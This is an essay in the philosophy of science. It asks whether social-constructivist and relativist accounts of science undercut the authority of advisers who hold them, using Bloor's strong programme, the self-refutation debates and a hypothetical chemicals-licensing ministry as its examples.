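# Reflexivity and the authority of expert advice based on social-constructivist accounts of science

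## What social constructivists say about science, and the objection to their advice

Social constructivism about science is the view that social processes help settle what a scientific community accepts as known. These processes include negotiation among researchers, the interests of their funders and the habits of their institutions. Constructivists differ over how much of science these processes settle. Some also advise governments and courts, and their advice faces an old objection. If social processes settle what experts believe, they also settle what constructivists believe about experts, so a government seems to have no reason to take the constructivists' word. Plato argued along related lines against Protagoras, who taught that man is the measure of all things. Early in the twentieth century, critics accused the sociologist Karl Mannheim of self-refuting relativism (Schantz and Seidel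 2011, *The Problem of Relativism in the Sociology of (Scientific) Knowledge*). The same objection now arises about advice on AI safety, a field whose members dispute their own methods of evaluation.

### What the field studies

Most of the constructivists discussed here work in science and technology studies (STS), a field that treats science and technology as social activities. Sismondo (2010), in *An Introduction to Science and Technology Studies*, introduces the field through the picture of science it reacted against, in which science has a consistent method and scientists who consider the same evidence accept and reject the same hypotheses. This picture leaves sociologists little to explain, except perhaps why some scientists get things wrong. Shapin (1995), in *Here and Everywhere*, cites the sociologist Joseph Ben-David, who still held in 1971 that there could be no sociology of authentically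 scientific knowledge.

Two lines of thought weakened this picture. One came from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who described science in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) as going through changes of paradigm, the shared framework within which a community does its research. Schantz and Seidel quote his remark that in the choice between paradigms "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community".

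The other is the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine, which holds that nobody can test a theory in isolation. A prediction always draws on the theory together with data, instruments and further assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show which of these is at fault. Sismondo's example is Newton, whose predictions of the moon's path did not match his data. Newton kept his theory of gravity, decided that the observations must be wrong, and fudged them. Later physicists traced the mismatch to the optical assumptions used to interpret the data, and once they changed those, the theory predicted very well. Newton's judgement was more or less right, but his evidence alone did not establish it. Constructivists want to know how such judgements depend on training, trust in colleagues, reputation and what a journal will accept.

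*What is STS?*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, divides the field into two streams. Researchers in the first stream study how science works, including what makes scientific facts credible and how new disciplines emerge. Researchers in the second study the effects and control of science and technology, and ask who should take part in technical decisions and how societies should measure risks and set safety standards. According to Sismondo, the two streams were once almost separate fields that shared an acronym, but they have since blended. People who work on both sets of questions are likely to end up advising regulators. Sheila Jasanoff, whom the podcast Social Science Bites (2022) calls a pioneer of STS, trained in law, holds her chair at Harvard's school of government, and describes herself as a constructivist.

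### Institutions, theories and facts

Calling something a social construction can mean several things, some obvious and some very hard to believe. In *Constructed Worlds, Contested Truths*, the philosopher Maria Baghramian separates claims about institutions, about theories and about facts.

Almost nobody disputes that institutions are socially constructed. Money, universities and the game of chess exist because people collectively treat certain things as having certain functions. Baghramian uses John Searle's formula for this, "X counts as Y in context C". A piece of paper counts as a banknote only within a particular set of rules and expectations. Banknotes are still real, and there are facts about how much one is worth. The institutions of science (journals, laboratories, professorships, review panels) are social constructions in this sense, and a physicist can accept this without giving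 up anything.

In its mild form, the claim about theories is that people make them in language, following norms that their institutions sanction, which is close to a truism. In its philosophical form, the claim is a kind of anti-realism. Nelson Goodman held that people make stars much as they make constellations, by drawing certain boundaries and not others, since nothing dictates where the boundaries go. Richard Rorty said that before anyone describes something as a dinosaur, or as anything else, it makes no sense to claim that it is "out there" with properties. Paul Boghossian, the best-known critic of these views, answers that science led people to believe in dinosaurs but did not make it true that dinosaurs existed.

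Baghramian thinks Boghossian answers Goodman and Rorty too quickly, because his answer presupposes the separation of world and description that they reject. But she also finds that their position implies at most that what exists is relative to a set of concepts, which is a much weaker claim than that truth depends on culture. The dispute seems to matter less for questions about advice than its intensity suggests, since a follower of Goodman and a convinced realist could agree entirely about which solvents damage the liver.

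The claim about facts goes furthest, and it is usually associated with the French anthropologist and sociologist of science Bruno Latour. He proposed that the "out-there-ness" of a fact is the consequence of scientific work rather than its cause. In his notorious example, modern examiners diagnosed the pharaoh Ramses II with tuberculosis, but Latour considers it an anachronism to say that he died of it, because Robert Koch identified the bacillus only in the nineteenth century. Baghramian calls this a rather crazy view but denies that it is relativism. As she reconstructs it, Latour holds that tuberculosis came into existence partly through what Koch did, that Ramses died before Koch did it, and that tuberculosis therefore did not kill him. Each step is a claim about what is true, rather than what is "true for us".

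The strongest constructivist claims rest on an argument from underdetermination, the idea that the available evidence is never enough to determine which theory to choose. Andrew Pickering, for example, argues that one can always invent further theories to explain a given set of facts. Scientists then have to rely on judgement, and the constructivist adds that values, careers and money influence that judgement. Boghossian objects with Duhem's own example of an astronomer who sees an unexpected star. In principle the astronomer could revise his theory of the telescope instead of his theory of the heavens, but many experiments on the ground support the theory of the telescope, and it would be absurd to count each look at the sky as a fresh test of it. Baghramian gives the constructivist's reply that this reluctance to question the accepted background is what needs explaining. Boghossian seems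 right about the telescope, where the background has independent support. Whether he is right about other cases depends on whether their background theories have similar support, which will vary from one science to another.

### The strong programme

The best-known attempt to turn such ideas into a research method is the strong programme, which David Bloor, Barry Barnes and colleagues developed at Edinburgh from the 1970s. It starts from an unusual definition of knowledge. Timur explains in *Reflexivity, Relativism, and Self-Refutation* that, for Bloor, a sociologist should count as knowledge whatever people confidently hold to and live by, true or not. Bloor then laid down four tenets, all of which can be illustrated by the eighteenth-century chemists who gave up phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly release, and came to believe in oxygen.

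- Causality: sociologists look for the conditions that bring beliefs about, and some of these will not be social. A sociologist asks which experiments, teachers and instruments led chemists to believe in oxygen.
- Impartiality: true and false beliefs both need explaining. She asks about the chemists who stayed with phlogiston and also about those who left it.
- Symmetry: the same types of cause explain both. If she cites loyalty to a teacher to explain why some chemists kept phlogiston, she looks for loyalties among the converts to oxygen too.
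- Reflexivity: the same patterns of explanation apply to sociology. She expects her own beliefs about the chemists to have causes of these types, such as the department that trained her.

The tenet of symmetry provoked most of the quarrel. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science whom Bloor opposed, explained rational beliefs by the logic of science and left sociologists to explain only the lapses from rationality. Bloor wanted the same style of explanation for both rational beliefs and lapses. Critics took him to be saying that all beliefs are equally good. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), he said they had mistaken equal curiosity about true and false beliefs for equal validity. He pointed out that the rule presupposes that some beliefs are true and others false, because otherwise there would be nothing to be symmetrical about. He also called it "completely indefensible" to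 read the strong programme as the view that evidence does not influence scientists.

That position is methodological relativism: the researcher explains all beliefs in the same way, however she evaluates them. It is compatible with thinking that the believers in oxygen were right and had good reasons. Epistemological relativism goes much further, holding that knowledge or justification exists only relative to standards between which there is no neutral choice. Timur finds Bloor ambiguous between the two, since Bloor wrote in a paper with Barnes that a relativist cannot justify his preferences in absolute or context-independent terms. In the interview, Bloor defends relativism as the denial of absolute knowledge, but most working scientists would accept much of what he lists under that heading (knowledge is partial, theories are open to revision). It seems fairest to attribute methodological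 relativism to the whole programme and to treat epistemological relativism as an addition that some of its members made some of the time.

### A committee and a ministry

Suppose a ministry that licenses industrial chemicals asks a committee of STS researchers who hold these views to study how its risk assessors work. The committee sits in on meetings for a year and reads the files. It reports that the ministry's assessments reflect the assessors' institutional habits: they give most weight to the types of study they learned to run, and they apply a safety margin that they inherited from their predecessors and cannot explain. The committee recommends that a second group from outside the ministry assess each chemical separately, and that the two groups publish their reasons wherever they disagree.

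The finding about habits is advice on what is true, while the new procedure is advice on what to do. Whether to adopt the procedure also depends on judgments such as how long manufacturers should wait for a licence and how much the ministry should spend to avoid one more harmful approval. A minister could accept the finding and still reject the procedure as too slow. She could also consider the evidence about habits weak but adopt the procedure because the public wants outsiders involved.

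The people who advise the minister can likewise have two kinds of standing. Epistemic authority gives others reason to believe what someone says because that person says it. The minister relies on it, or "defers", when she accepts the finding without repeating the year of fieldwork. Political legitimacy is a right to influence public decisions that those affected have reason to accept. The manufacturer's own toxicologist may know more about a solvent than anybody else and still have no right to set the legal limit. The people who live next to the factory have a claim to be heard about the limit, though nobody should take their word on liver enzymes. Much STS work on participation concerns legitimacy, while the objection to constructivist advice is mainly about epistemic authority. A committee that lost all its authority on matters of fact could still have a mandate to propose a procedure,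 but it would need to give the minister reasons that she can check for herself.

### The objection in four steps

The ministry's chief assessor reads the report and answers that the committee has institutional habits too. Sociologists of science have their own journals, teachers and favourite types of study, and a career in STS does not usually begin with the discovery that the experts were fine. Spelled out, his answer is the self-undermining objection:

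1. Social processes, and not evidence alone, settle what a scientific community accepts.
2. A claim that social processes settle in this way does not merit deference.
3. Social processes settle sociological findings about science in this way too.
4. So advice that rests on those findings does not merit deference.

The conclusion follows from (2) and (3) if advice has no more authority than the findings it rests on. Premise (1) is the reason to believe (3), because sociologists of science are a scientific community and the tenet of reflexivity rules out treating them as a special case. The argument does not show that the committee's finding is false; at most, it removes the minister's reason to accept the finding on the committee's word.

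The constructivism that (1) requires is a causal claim about acceptance, namely that evidence does not fully settle what a community accepts and social processes help to settle the rest. The strong programme makes roughly this claim. It includes a little of what Esmkhani calls the contingency thesis, on which human knowledge is a contingent achievement: with the same evidence and different social arrangements, the community might have accepted something else. The truism that people make theories is too weak to support (1), and so is the claim about institutions. Journals and ministries exist by agreement, but it does not follow that agreement decides what the journals print about solvents. Refuting Goodman's claim about stars or Latour's about the bacillus would not refute (1), because (1) does not depend on either.

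The claim about facts would count against the objection, because a community that makes the facts is usually the best authority on them. A chess federation, for example, decides by vote what counts as a legal move, so a beginner who wants to know the rules should defer to it. If toxicologists made facts about toxicity in the same way, the minister would have good reason to ask them. Premise (2) is therefore false as it stands, and the objector has to restrict it to matters that the community does not bring about, such as what a solvent does to a liver or what the assessors do in their meetings.

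The words "not evidence alone" also cover a wide range of meanings, and the objector has to keep to one of them throughout. They could mean that social causes work alongside evidence, as when a chemist believes a result partly because she trusts the laboratory that published it. Premise (1) is then hard to deny, but (2) becomes implausible, because nearly everything people sensibly accept on an expert's word has social causes of that sort. Or the words could mean that social processes mostly determine what a community accepts, and that the evidence would have allowed it to reach a different conclusion. Premise (2) looks much more plausible on that reading, but (1) then needs case-by-case support that a general argument from underdetermination does not provide.

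### Four ways to answer

A constructivist who wants to go on advising can weaken (1). She can say that both social processes and evidence influence what scientists accept, and that the balance differs from case to case. Bloor's remarks about evidence in the interview suggest this view. The committee would then claim that habit shifted some assessments somewhat, and would concede that habit may have shifted its own report too. This position is modest and believable, but less dramatic. If evidence mostly determined the assessments in the ministry's files, the committee has to show where habit led to error before it can ask for a new procedure.

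The constructivist can deny (2). Timur quotes Bloor's view that whether a belief is true "has nothing to do with whether it has a cause", and adds that this may be an attack on a straw man, since a critic need not think that causes make beliefs false. Bloor's view also does not fully address (2), which is about deference. A claim can be true by luck, and the minister would still have had no reason to take it on trust. To justify denying (2), the constructivist has to show that social processes can settle claims in a way that tends to get them right. This seems possible, since laboratories also use a social process when they check each other's results. But denying (2) defends the chief assessor's authority as much as the committee's. If social causes do not by themselves remove a claim's authority, the committee cannot discredit the ministry's assessments just by finding habits behind them.

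She can exempt sociology from (3), but Bloor himself ruled this out when he wrote the tenet of reflexivity, because sociology would otherwise be a standing refutation of its own theories. His account of how the strong programme began also fits (3) rather well. He told Briatte that David Edge, a former radio astronomer, appointed the Edinburgh group and probably picked people with scientific habits of mind. Bloor thought that a philosopher, a sociologist and a historian with a more humanistic outlook might have combined their subjects into something totally different. An exemption would also need a reason. If the reason were that sociologists have a method that keeps their own interests out, toxicologists could claim to have one too. Later writers have argued at length about how far sociologists should apply their theories to themselves, but few have asked for an exemption.

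She can also accept (4), go on studying science, and stop advising anyone about it, or advise only as a citizen with a right to be heard. This is consistent, but (1) and (2) alone already remove deference from every scientific community, so the minister could take nobody's word about the solvent. The chief assessor cannot accept that result any more than the committee can, since his own assessments would lose deference too. He can only present the argument as a consequence of what the committee believes. It then depends on whether the committee believes (2), and nothing in Bloor's four tenets commits the committee to that.

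## Is relativism about scientific knowledge self-refuting?

The chief assessor would have an easier case if the committee's members were epistemological relativists. He could then argue, without discussing deference, that their position contradicts itself or that nobody could have a reason to hold it. This charge is much older than the sociology of science, and it concerns whether a thesis is true and justified, regardless of who asserts it.

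### Protagoras and his opponents

Protagoras taught that things are to each person as they appear to that person. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates takes this to mean that whatever seems true to a person is true for that person. Plato then uses the doctrine against Protagoras. Many people think Protagoras is wrong, and by his own doctrine what they think is true, so he has to agree that he is wrong. Lockie (2003) notes in *Relativism and Reflexivity* that this type of argument was called *peritrope*, or reversal, in Plato's day. This brief version of the argument has a gap, because Protagoras only has to grant that his doctrine is false *for his opponents* and can still hold that it is true for him. Relativists therefore usually reply that the argument begs the question.

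The philosopher Harvey Siegel, in a chapter of the collection edited by Schantz and Seidel, draws a further argument from Plato. If no sincere opinion can be false, then calling a belief false only means that one does not hold it. Protagoras's doctrine is then true only in the sense that Protagoras holds it.

Few sociologists make truth depend on individuals, so Siegel defines epistemological relativism as the view that a claim's truth and justification are relative to standards, and that there is no neutral way to choose between those standards. Suppose one toxicologist counts only studies on live animals and another also accepts cell cultures. According to the relativist, "this solvent damages the liver" may be justified under one set of standards and unjustified under the other, with no neutral way to choose between them.

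Siegel then replaces the claim about the solvent with relativism itself. Its truth and justifiability now depend on the standards used, and there is no neutral way to choose between standards that favour it and standards that do not. The relativist wants to say that her view of knowledge is better than the absolutist's, but that requires a standard that binds them both, and her view is that none exists. If she stops claiming that her view is better, it is hard to see what she and the absolutist still disagree about.

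Siegel calls this incoherence and adds that it undermines the notion of truth. That seems too strong for a relativism about standards. A toxicologist can be wrong by the standards of her own laboratory, so this relativism, unlike that of Protagoras, leaves room for error. Applying the definition to itself produces one more instance of the definition, not a contradiction. But the relativist can no longer offer people with other standards a reason to accept her view. McGrew's version of this conclusion, in *Scientific Progress, Relativism, and Self-Refutation*, is that if relativism holds for all inquiry, nobody can ever have a good reason to believe it.

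Even this needs the further premise that a reason is good only if nobody else rejects the standards it rests on. Relativists will deny that premise. Absolutists should also hesitate to accept it, because for almost any belief we can imagine someone whose standards exclude the evidence for it.

### True for whom?

The philosopher Mary Hesse defended the strong programme against the charge of self-refutation, in an exchange that Timur reconstructs. In her version of the relativist thesis, all criteria of truth are relative to a local culture, and people can know things to be true only in senses of "know" and "true" that are also relative to that culture. The critic asks what grounds there could be for asserting this. Hesse answered that the critic wants absolute grounds, which the relativist has given up. Someone who asserts the thesis does so by the criteria of her own culture, and if that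 culture accepts the thesis, it is true relative to that culture. For Hesse, whether criteria of knowledge are absolute or relative is a metaphysical question, and neither answer contradicts itself.

Robert Nola replied that "the thesis is true relative to that culture" is itself an absolute claim. Timur illustrates this with a community of creationists. It may be true relative to their culture that the universe is about seven thousand years old, but this is a description of the creationists, which a geologist could accept as readily as they could. Timur agrees with Nola and concludes that a relativist presupposes some absolute truth in stating her view. This objection differs from Plato's, which is that relativism implies its own falsity.

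Hesse could add another qualifier and say it is true relative to our culture that the thesis is true relative to our culture. Nola could then repeat his reply. Lockie examines most carefully where this leads. He takes truth within a perspective as basic, where a perspective may be a culture, a paradigm or a single person's outlook. A statement is absolutely true if it is true in every perspective, and relatively true if it is true in some but not all. Relativism is then the thesis that no statement is true in every perspective.

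If relativism is true in every perspective, there is one absolute truth, and the relativist has to accept what Lockie calls absolute relativism, on which everything is relative except relativism. If it is not, she holds a reflexive relativism, on which relativism is true in her perspective and false in some others. Lockie finds that most relativists who consider the question choose the reflexive version, and Hesse seems to be one of them.

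Lockie argues that reflexive relativism is either incoherent or absolute relativism in disguise. The position can be laid out as a table with three columns, one for each of three perspectives. The row for "this solvent damages the liver" reads true, true, false, and the row for relativism reads true, false, false. The table is consistent as long as no row reads "true" all the way across. Lockie's objection applies to the person who draws it up, who claims to see all three columns and to know that no row is true throughout. If she means this as a fact about the table, she has made an absolute claim. If she means that it is true only in her own column, she needs another row for that claim, and then has to say something about the enlarged table. She can go on like this indefinitely, but each step only postpones the absolute claim.

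A relativist might say that the regress is harmless because she is willing to add a qualifier whenever anyone asks for one. Lockie considers this reply and seems right to reject it. A general promise to treat every such claim as relative, at any level, is again a claim about all perspectives. She could refuse to generalise and answer each challenge as it comes, but then she would no longer be defending a thesis.

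His other objection appeals to the relativists' own ethic of taking each outlook on its own terms. The absolutist says that absolutism is not just true for her. A relativist who answers "of course, that is true for you" has rejected her own account of what she meant.

Absolute relativism, the view that relativism is the one absolute truth, avoids these difficulties. Lockie grants that it is formally possible but does not think anyone could seriously hold it. A person who did would presumably also claim to *know* that it was true, which would be an absolute truth about knowledge, and others about rationality and meaning would probably follow. Once she accepts some absolute truths, how many there are is open to ordinary argument.

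### Leaving a perspective

If relativism is so hard to state, it needs a good argument in its favour. The usual one starts from a premise nearly everyone grants, that people always judge from some point of view. W. V. O. Quine wrote that there is no "cosmic exile" from all conceptual schemes. The relativist argues that a non-relative judgement would require getting outside one's scheme, which nobody can do, so all judgement is relative.

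Siegel objects that "getting outside one's scheme" is ambiguous. It can mean leaving the perspective one happens to have, or leaving every perspective at once. Leaving every perspective is impossible, but people leave particular ones all the time. Children of three or four who can count will say that there is no number between 1 and 2, and cannot make sense of the suggestion that there is. A few years later, they readily accept 1.5. Siegel's other examples are the people who learned from the microscope that some things are too small to see, and Georg Cantor's proof that infinite sets come in different sizes. In each case, people moved to a new framework and could say why it was better, without standing outside all frameworks. Karl Popper said that we are prisoners of our frameworks only in a Pickwickian sense, since we can always break out into one that is "better and roomier".

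The relativist can reply that, as Siegel admits, the older child judges from within her new arithmetic that it is better. People who move to a worse framework presumably also feel that they have improved. In a passage that McGrew quotes, Thomas Kuhn observed that scientific revolutions end in total victory for one camp, and that the winners are hardly likely to call the result less than progress. So the fact that people approve of their change of framework does not show that their approval is neutral.

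Popper's word "roomier" suggests a better answer. The older child can do all the younger one's counting and explain why the younger one found nothing between 1 and 2, but the younger child cannot explain the older one's answer. When one framework contains another in this way, comparing them does not just favour whoever makes the comparison. Some pairs of frameworks are probably not like this, and the relativist has a stronger case there. But the fact that everyone judges from some standpoint does not establish relativism everywhere, as her argument was supposed to show.

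### The case for relativism from Edinburgh

According to Siegel, Barry Barnes and David Bloor based their relativism on this argument, but there is more to their case. In a 1982 paper, they claimed that the scientific study of knowledge requires relativism. They rejected the views that all beliefs are equally true and that all are equally false, because both run into technical difficulties. They proposed instead that all beliefs are on a par with respect to the causes of their credibility, which is the tenet of symmetry again. Siegel points out that an absolutist can accept this tenet.

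Barnes and Bloor went further, using the example of two tribes that each prefer their own beliefs. They wrote that a relativist accepts that his own preferences depend on context as much as the tribes' do, and that his justifications end at some principle or alleged fact with only local credibility. For him, it makes no sense to say that some standards are really rational, as distinct from locally accepted as rational, a position that an absolutist cannot accept.

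The best support for the step may be what Barnes calls finitism, the view that no rule or concept fixes its own future applications. In his chapter for Schantz and Seidel, he imagines a chain of objects running from red to yellow, each indistinguishable in colour from the next. Someone who calls each object "red" because it matches the last will never find a point at which to stop. He also cites Kuhn's observation that measurements never agree perfectly with theoretical predictions, so scientists have to decide what counts as reasonable agreement, and their conventions for this differ enormously between contexts. Bloor similarly said in 2004 that any measure of how well evidence supports a claim is a collective choice, which people have to sustain as a convention. If he is right, one cannot remove the social part of a justification and keep the rest.

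On this account, Bloor's relativism is mainly the denial of absolute knowledge that he defended in the interview. He invited his critics to produce their absolute standards and explain by what miracle they had obtained them. He does not deny the physical world. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, quotes him as saying that the sociology of knowledge presupposes reliable senses, and that people share an environment with a determinate structure. His challenge to the critics has some force, since even Siegel (1986), who found the arguments that relativism is incoherent as compelling as ever, conceded in *Relativism, truth, and incoherence* that nobody had yet worked out a defensible version of absolutism.

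Siegel's later reply to Bloor separates the support that evidence gives to a claim from the procedure by which people measure that support. This seems correct as far as it goes. A ministry can decide by convention how many rats to test, but it cannot decide whether results in rats are a guide to what happens in people. Bloor's challenge also relies on an ambiguity in the word "absolute". It can mean a standard reached from no perspective at all, which his critics do not need. It can also mean a standard that is better than its rivals whoever accepts it. His critics do need standards of this second kind, but Bloor gives no reason to think that having them would take a miracle. Finitism shows that people need conventions to apply their standards, but it does not follow that all conventions are equally good.

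The variety of human belief is also weaker evidence for relativism than it looks. Lohkivi (1998), in *Pursuing Consistency in Relativist Sociology of Scientific Knowledge*, reports an example from the philosopher William Newton-Smith. In Galileo's time, people supported the belief in seven planets by pointing to the seven "windows" in the human head. They also believed that God had made a harmonious universe in which the heavens and the human being mirror each other, and anyone who believed that today would probably count the windows as evidence too. The difference lies in what they believed about the universe, not in their standards of evidence, and one can argue about such beliefs in the ordinary way. Not every disagreement between cultures will turn out like this, but a relativist has to rule out this kind of explanation before calling a disagreement a clash of standards.

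Martin Kusch states the core of relativism in a form that avoids most of these problems. In *Epistemic relativism, scepticism, pluralism* (2017), he says that all epistemic relativists hold that nobody can show, neutrally and without begging the question, that one system of epistemic standards is better than the others. He calls this "No-metajustification". It may be supported by the ancient problem of the criterion, which is that people need a standard to recognise cases of knowledge but need cases of knowledge to choose a standard.

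No-metajustification is a claim about what anyone can show, so one system could still be superior even if nobody can prove this to people who use another. The claim can also be applied to itself without refuting itself, because its defender can argue from standards she shares with her readers and admit that somebody with very different standards might not be persuaded. But she has not claimed that truth varies from one place to another, so many absolutists could agree with her.

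### Two explanations of one belief

Another of Siegel's arguments is closer to the giving of advice. He imagines two groups of sociologists studying the mid-twentieth-century analytic philosophers who believed that relativism is incoherent. One group, in Edinburgh, explains the belief by the power structure of prestigious universities, their rewards and the way they select students. The other group, in the United States around the sociologist Robert Merton, explains it by social forces that encouraged respect for common sense and so made Plato's arguments attractive. Both sets of causes could operate together, so Siegel has to suppose that the two accounts are incompatible.

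Barnes and Bloor regard the choice between the Edinburgh account of science and the American account associated with Merton as a scientific matter. But if they are relativists about all judgement, it seems they can say only that each account is credible within its own group. Siegel concludes that a science of belief needs a notion of cause that does not vary with the group that uses it.

The ministry could easily run into this problem. Suppose a second committee reports that the assessors' safety margin comes from lobbying by a manufacturer, not from habit, as the STS researchers said. A second group of assessors would help against habit, but a lobbyist could influence both groups, so a rule about private meetings might do more good. The minister therefore needs to know which account is right, and telling her that each one convinces the committee that wrote it would not help.

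Barnes and Bloor have an answer, because the two committees share most of their standards. Both would accept a dated file as evidence. If the margin appears in a file from ten years before the manufacturer existed, both should give up the lobbying explanation. A relativist can endorse that verdict as correct relative to the standards they share.

The same answer works against another of Siegel's complaints. Barnes and Bloor wrote that "the balance of argument favours a relativist theory of knowledge". Siegel asks whether they mean that it does so for everyone, which no relativist can say, or only for members of their own community, which would give them no reason to tell anyone else. They could mean that it does so for anyone who argues by roughly the standards of academic writing, including Siegel. He would no doubt reply that the balance favours him by those standards, but they would then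 be having an ordinary argument.

Relativism is a bigger problem for the adviser when the standards really do differ. An absolutist can say that one of two groups is mistaken, even if she cannot convince it, whereas a relativist can say only that the group is mistaken by standards it rejects. A minister who shares her advisers' standards may never notice the difference, but it will matter to her if she wants them to settle a dispute about the standards themselves.

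### Reflexivity without relativism

Nola argued that Bloor's tenet of reflexivity already makes the strong programme relativist, and Timur answers him on two points.

Nola first argues that if sociologists arrive at a general theory of how people build theories, social causes will explain that theory too, so even philosophical doctrines will come and go with social conditions. Timur replies that a doctrine can change without being relative. Many philosophers have stopped looking for a timeless criterion that separates science from non-science, because science itself changes, yet they still firmly oppose relativism.

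Nola's other argument starts from a sociologist who believes in the strong programme because of certain social conditions. If "she believes it" means the same as "it is true for her", then the programme is true for her relative to those conditions, which is relativism. Timur answers that reflexivity implies only that her belief has social causes, and that relativism follows only if one also equates belief with truth for the believer. Only a relativist has any reason to accept that equation, and Nola himself thinks it is wrong.

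Timur compares the case with determinism. A determinist thinks that brain states cause all human behaviour, including belief, and he readily applies this to his own belief in determinism. Nobody calls him a relativist for this. A critic might still question the reliability of a belief with such causes, on the grounds that it isn't based on good reasons.

Timur's defence is narrower than it may appear, because it leaves open one of Nola's arguments. Reflexivity is a special case of the general tenet that all beliefs have causes, and Nola also tried to derive relativism from the general tenet. He argued that if social conditions cause a community to believe in its criteria of truth, then its judgements of truth can only be relative to those conditions. This argument seems to have the same gap as the others, though. It needs a further premise to get from the causes of a community's trust in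 a criterion to the merits of that criterion.

### Which views the charge reaches

The logical charge of self-refutation is strongest against the view that all truth is relative. Someone who holds this view has to exempt relativism itself, and then has no obvious reason not to exempt other claims. The charge is weaker against the view that all *justification* is relative. Someone who holds that view cannot offer a reason that everyone must accept, which is awkward for someone trying to persuade everyone but is not a contradiction.

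Relativism about a limited field can avoid refuting itself. As McGrew explains, incoherence is guaranteed only when the relativist thesis falls within its own scope, so one could consistently hold that history is relative and science is not, or the reverse. A sociologist could be a relativist about physics and nothing else. Limiting relativism in this way is harder for Bloor, because reflexivity brings sociology into the scope of his programme. The programme was also meant to cover all knowledge, and Barnes and Bloor presented their relativism as a theory of knowledge, so it would be hard to exempt relativism by calling it philosophy rather than a finding of sociology.

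The charge of self-refutation does not apply to the causal claims of the strong programme. Lohkivi points out that the old paradox depends on truth and falsity excluding each other, whereas Bloor's definition of knowledge leaves truth out. Critics have therefore had to restate the paradox. In one version, the claim that scientific knowledge is a product of its context is itself a product of its context, which a sociologist can simply accept.

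Methodological relativism also escapes the charge of self-refutation, since it is only a rule for explaining beliefs. Lockie discusses a related position, empirical relativism, which covers findings about how beliefs and standards vary between groups. He says that philosophers as such have no business disputing those findings. His only caveat is that the researcher cannot use her own evidence to establish the variation while treating that evidence as having no authority outside her own perspective. Some critics of the field have accepted the distinction between relativism as a doctrine and relativism as a method. In *What's wrong with relativism?*, a defence of the sociology of science, Collins (1998) credits the physicist Jean Bricmont with seeing that philosophical and methodological relativism differ.

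The committee's report on the ministry makes a causal claim of this kind. It attributes some features of the assessments to habit, and it does not imply that a solvent could be toxic for one ministry and harmless for another. If the chief assessor wants to discredit the committee's finding, he has to argue that social causes such as habit make findings unreliable, and he cannot settle that by logic alone.

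## When does a social explanation of a belief give a reason to doubt it?

Premise (2) of the self-undermining objection, that claims settled by social processes deserve no deference, is false as a general rule because some social processes help people get things right. The chief assessor can defend the narrower claim that an expert's word gives us no reason to accept her belief if all its causes are social ones that would have produced it whether or not it was true. We can tell whether the committee's findings or his own assessments are like this only by examining how their particular causes work.

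### Origins and reasons

One traditional answer to the assessor is that he commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream of a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is a poor reason to accept a chemical structure, but rejecting this one because of its origin would be silly, since chemists have plenty of other evidence for it.

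The minister is in a different position. She has not tested the solvent or spent a year sitting in on meetings, so her only reason to believe the experts is that they say so. How they came to say it therefore matters a great deal, and she commits no fallacy by asking about it, just as someone reading a thermometer commits none by asking whether the needle is stuck.

Philosophers call a reason of this kind an undercutting defeater. It is a reason to think that the support for a belief is unreliable, not that the belief is false. Suppose a laboratory reports that a solvent damaged the livers of its rats. A larger study that finds healthy livers is a reason to think the report false. News that a technician mixed up the samples is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the laboratory's evidence without settling whether the solvent damages livers. Littlejohn, in *Disagreement and Defeat*,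 applies the same distinction to disagreement between equally able people. He thinks that those who say such disagreement should lower one's confidence do better to argue that it undermines the support one's evidence seemed to give than that it supplies equally strong evidence for the other side.

If a social explanation of a belief gives any reason to doubt it, that reason is usually an undercutting one. The assessors' inherited safety margin, for example, is not evidence that any solvent is safe or dangerous.

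### Causes that operate whether or not the belief is true

Bloor replied to his critics that a belief's truth has nothing to do with whether it has a cause. He was arguing against an intuition he associated with Francis Bacon, that the human mind finds the truth if left alone and outside causes can only distort its work. Timur relates that Bloor answered with research on learning, in which people absorbed information better when somewhat anxious and hungry than when relaxed. Bloor also thought that theories need a social component because experience alone does not single out one theory. In a passage that Schantz and Seidel quote, he called this component "a necessary part of truth, not a sign of mere error".

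Moderate hunger makes people better at taking in what is in front of them, so the research on hunger is a good answer to anyone who thinks that all causes distort belief. But many causes of belief have no such benefit. Schantz and Seidel also quote the philosopher Richard Fumerton, who asks whether it is "just a coincidence" that he studied at Brown University and is a foundationalist (he holds that knowledge rests on basic beliefs that need no further support). If his teachers would have made him a foundationalist whether or not foundationalism is true, his belief gives other people no reason to share it, though he may still be right and have excellent arguments.

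Bloor's reply does not answer this objection, because the objection does not assume that causes produce error. The objection depends on whether the expert would have reached the same belief if it had been false. People often confuse this with whether she might easily have believed something else. A passer-by who sees smoke from a factory is a good witness even if she might easily have taken another street and never formed any belief about a fire.

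The same confusion can make the contingency thesis look more damaging than it is. If trained pathologists and the ministry's accountants examined the same liver slides, they would probably reach different conclusions. Their training would explain the difference, but that is no reason to distrust the pathologists. A critic who has shown that a conclusion depended on social arrangements still has to show that those arrangements were bad for studying livers.

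The strong programme does not supply this second step. Freedman (2005) describes it as exclusively descriptive, so a sociologist who follows it can stop after establishing that habit shaped an assessment. If she then tells a minister to distrust the assessment, she makes a further claim about how habit relates to the truth about solvents. The tenet of symmetry neither forbids this claim nor helps her support it.

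### Social causes that favour true belief

In *Realism and the strong program*, Tim Lewens (2005) argues that a scientific realist can accept all four of Bloor's tenets. To do so, the realist needs an externalist theory of knowledge, on which a belief can be justified by facts the believer may not know about, such as the reliability of the process that produced it. The right norms of reasoning may then differ between periods and communities, because a procedure that works well in one setting can work badly in another. Lewens thinks philosophers and sociologists could therefore work together to study which social factors favour true belief. He does not accept the Edinburgh claim that being rational is the same as being locally accepted as rational, and he cannot, because it would rule out asking whether a community's accepted methods are any good.

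Iseda makes a similar proposal in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*. He notices that sociologists use the word "social" in two senses. In the first, social factors are influences from outside the evidence, such as class interest or political ideology. In the second, science is social because a community with its own norms and procedures produces it, which is compatible with science being fully rational. Iseda then compares science with a country that has an unusually low crime rate. Sociologists would look for the social causes of the difference rather than insist that the country is just like the others. Iseda argues that they should likewise look for the norms and procedures that explain why scientists are unusually good at producing new phenomena and controlling them (for example, people have built aeroplanes that fly using aerodynamics, but not using crystal balls).

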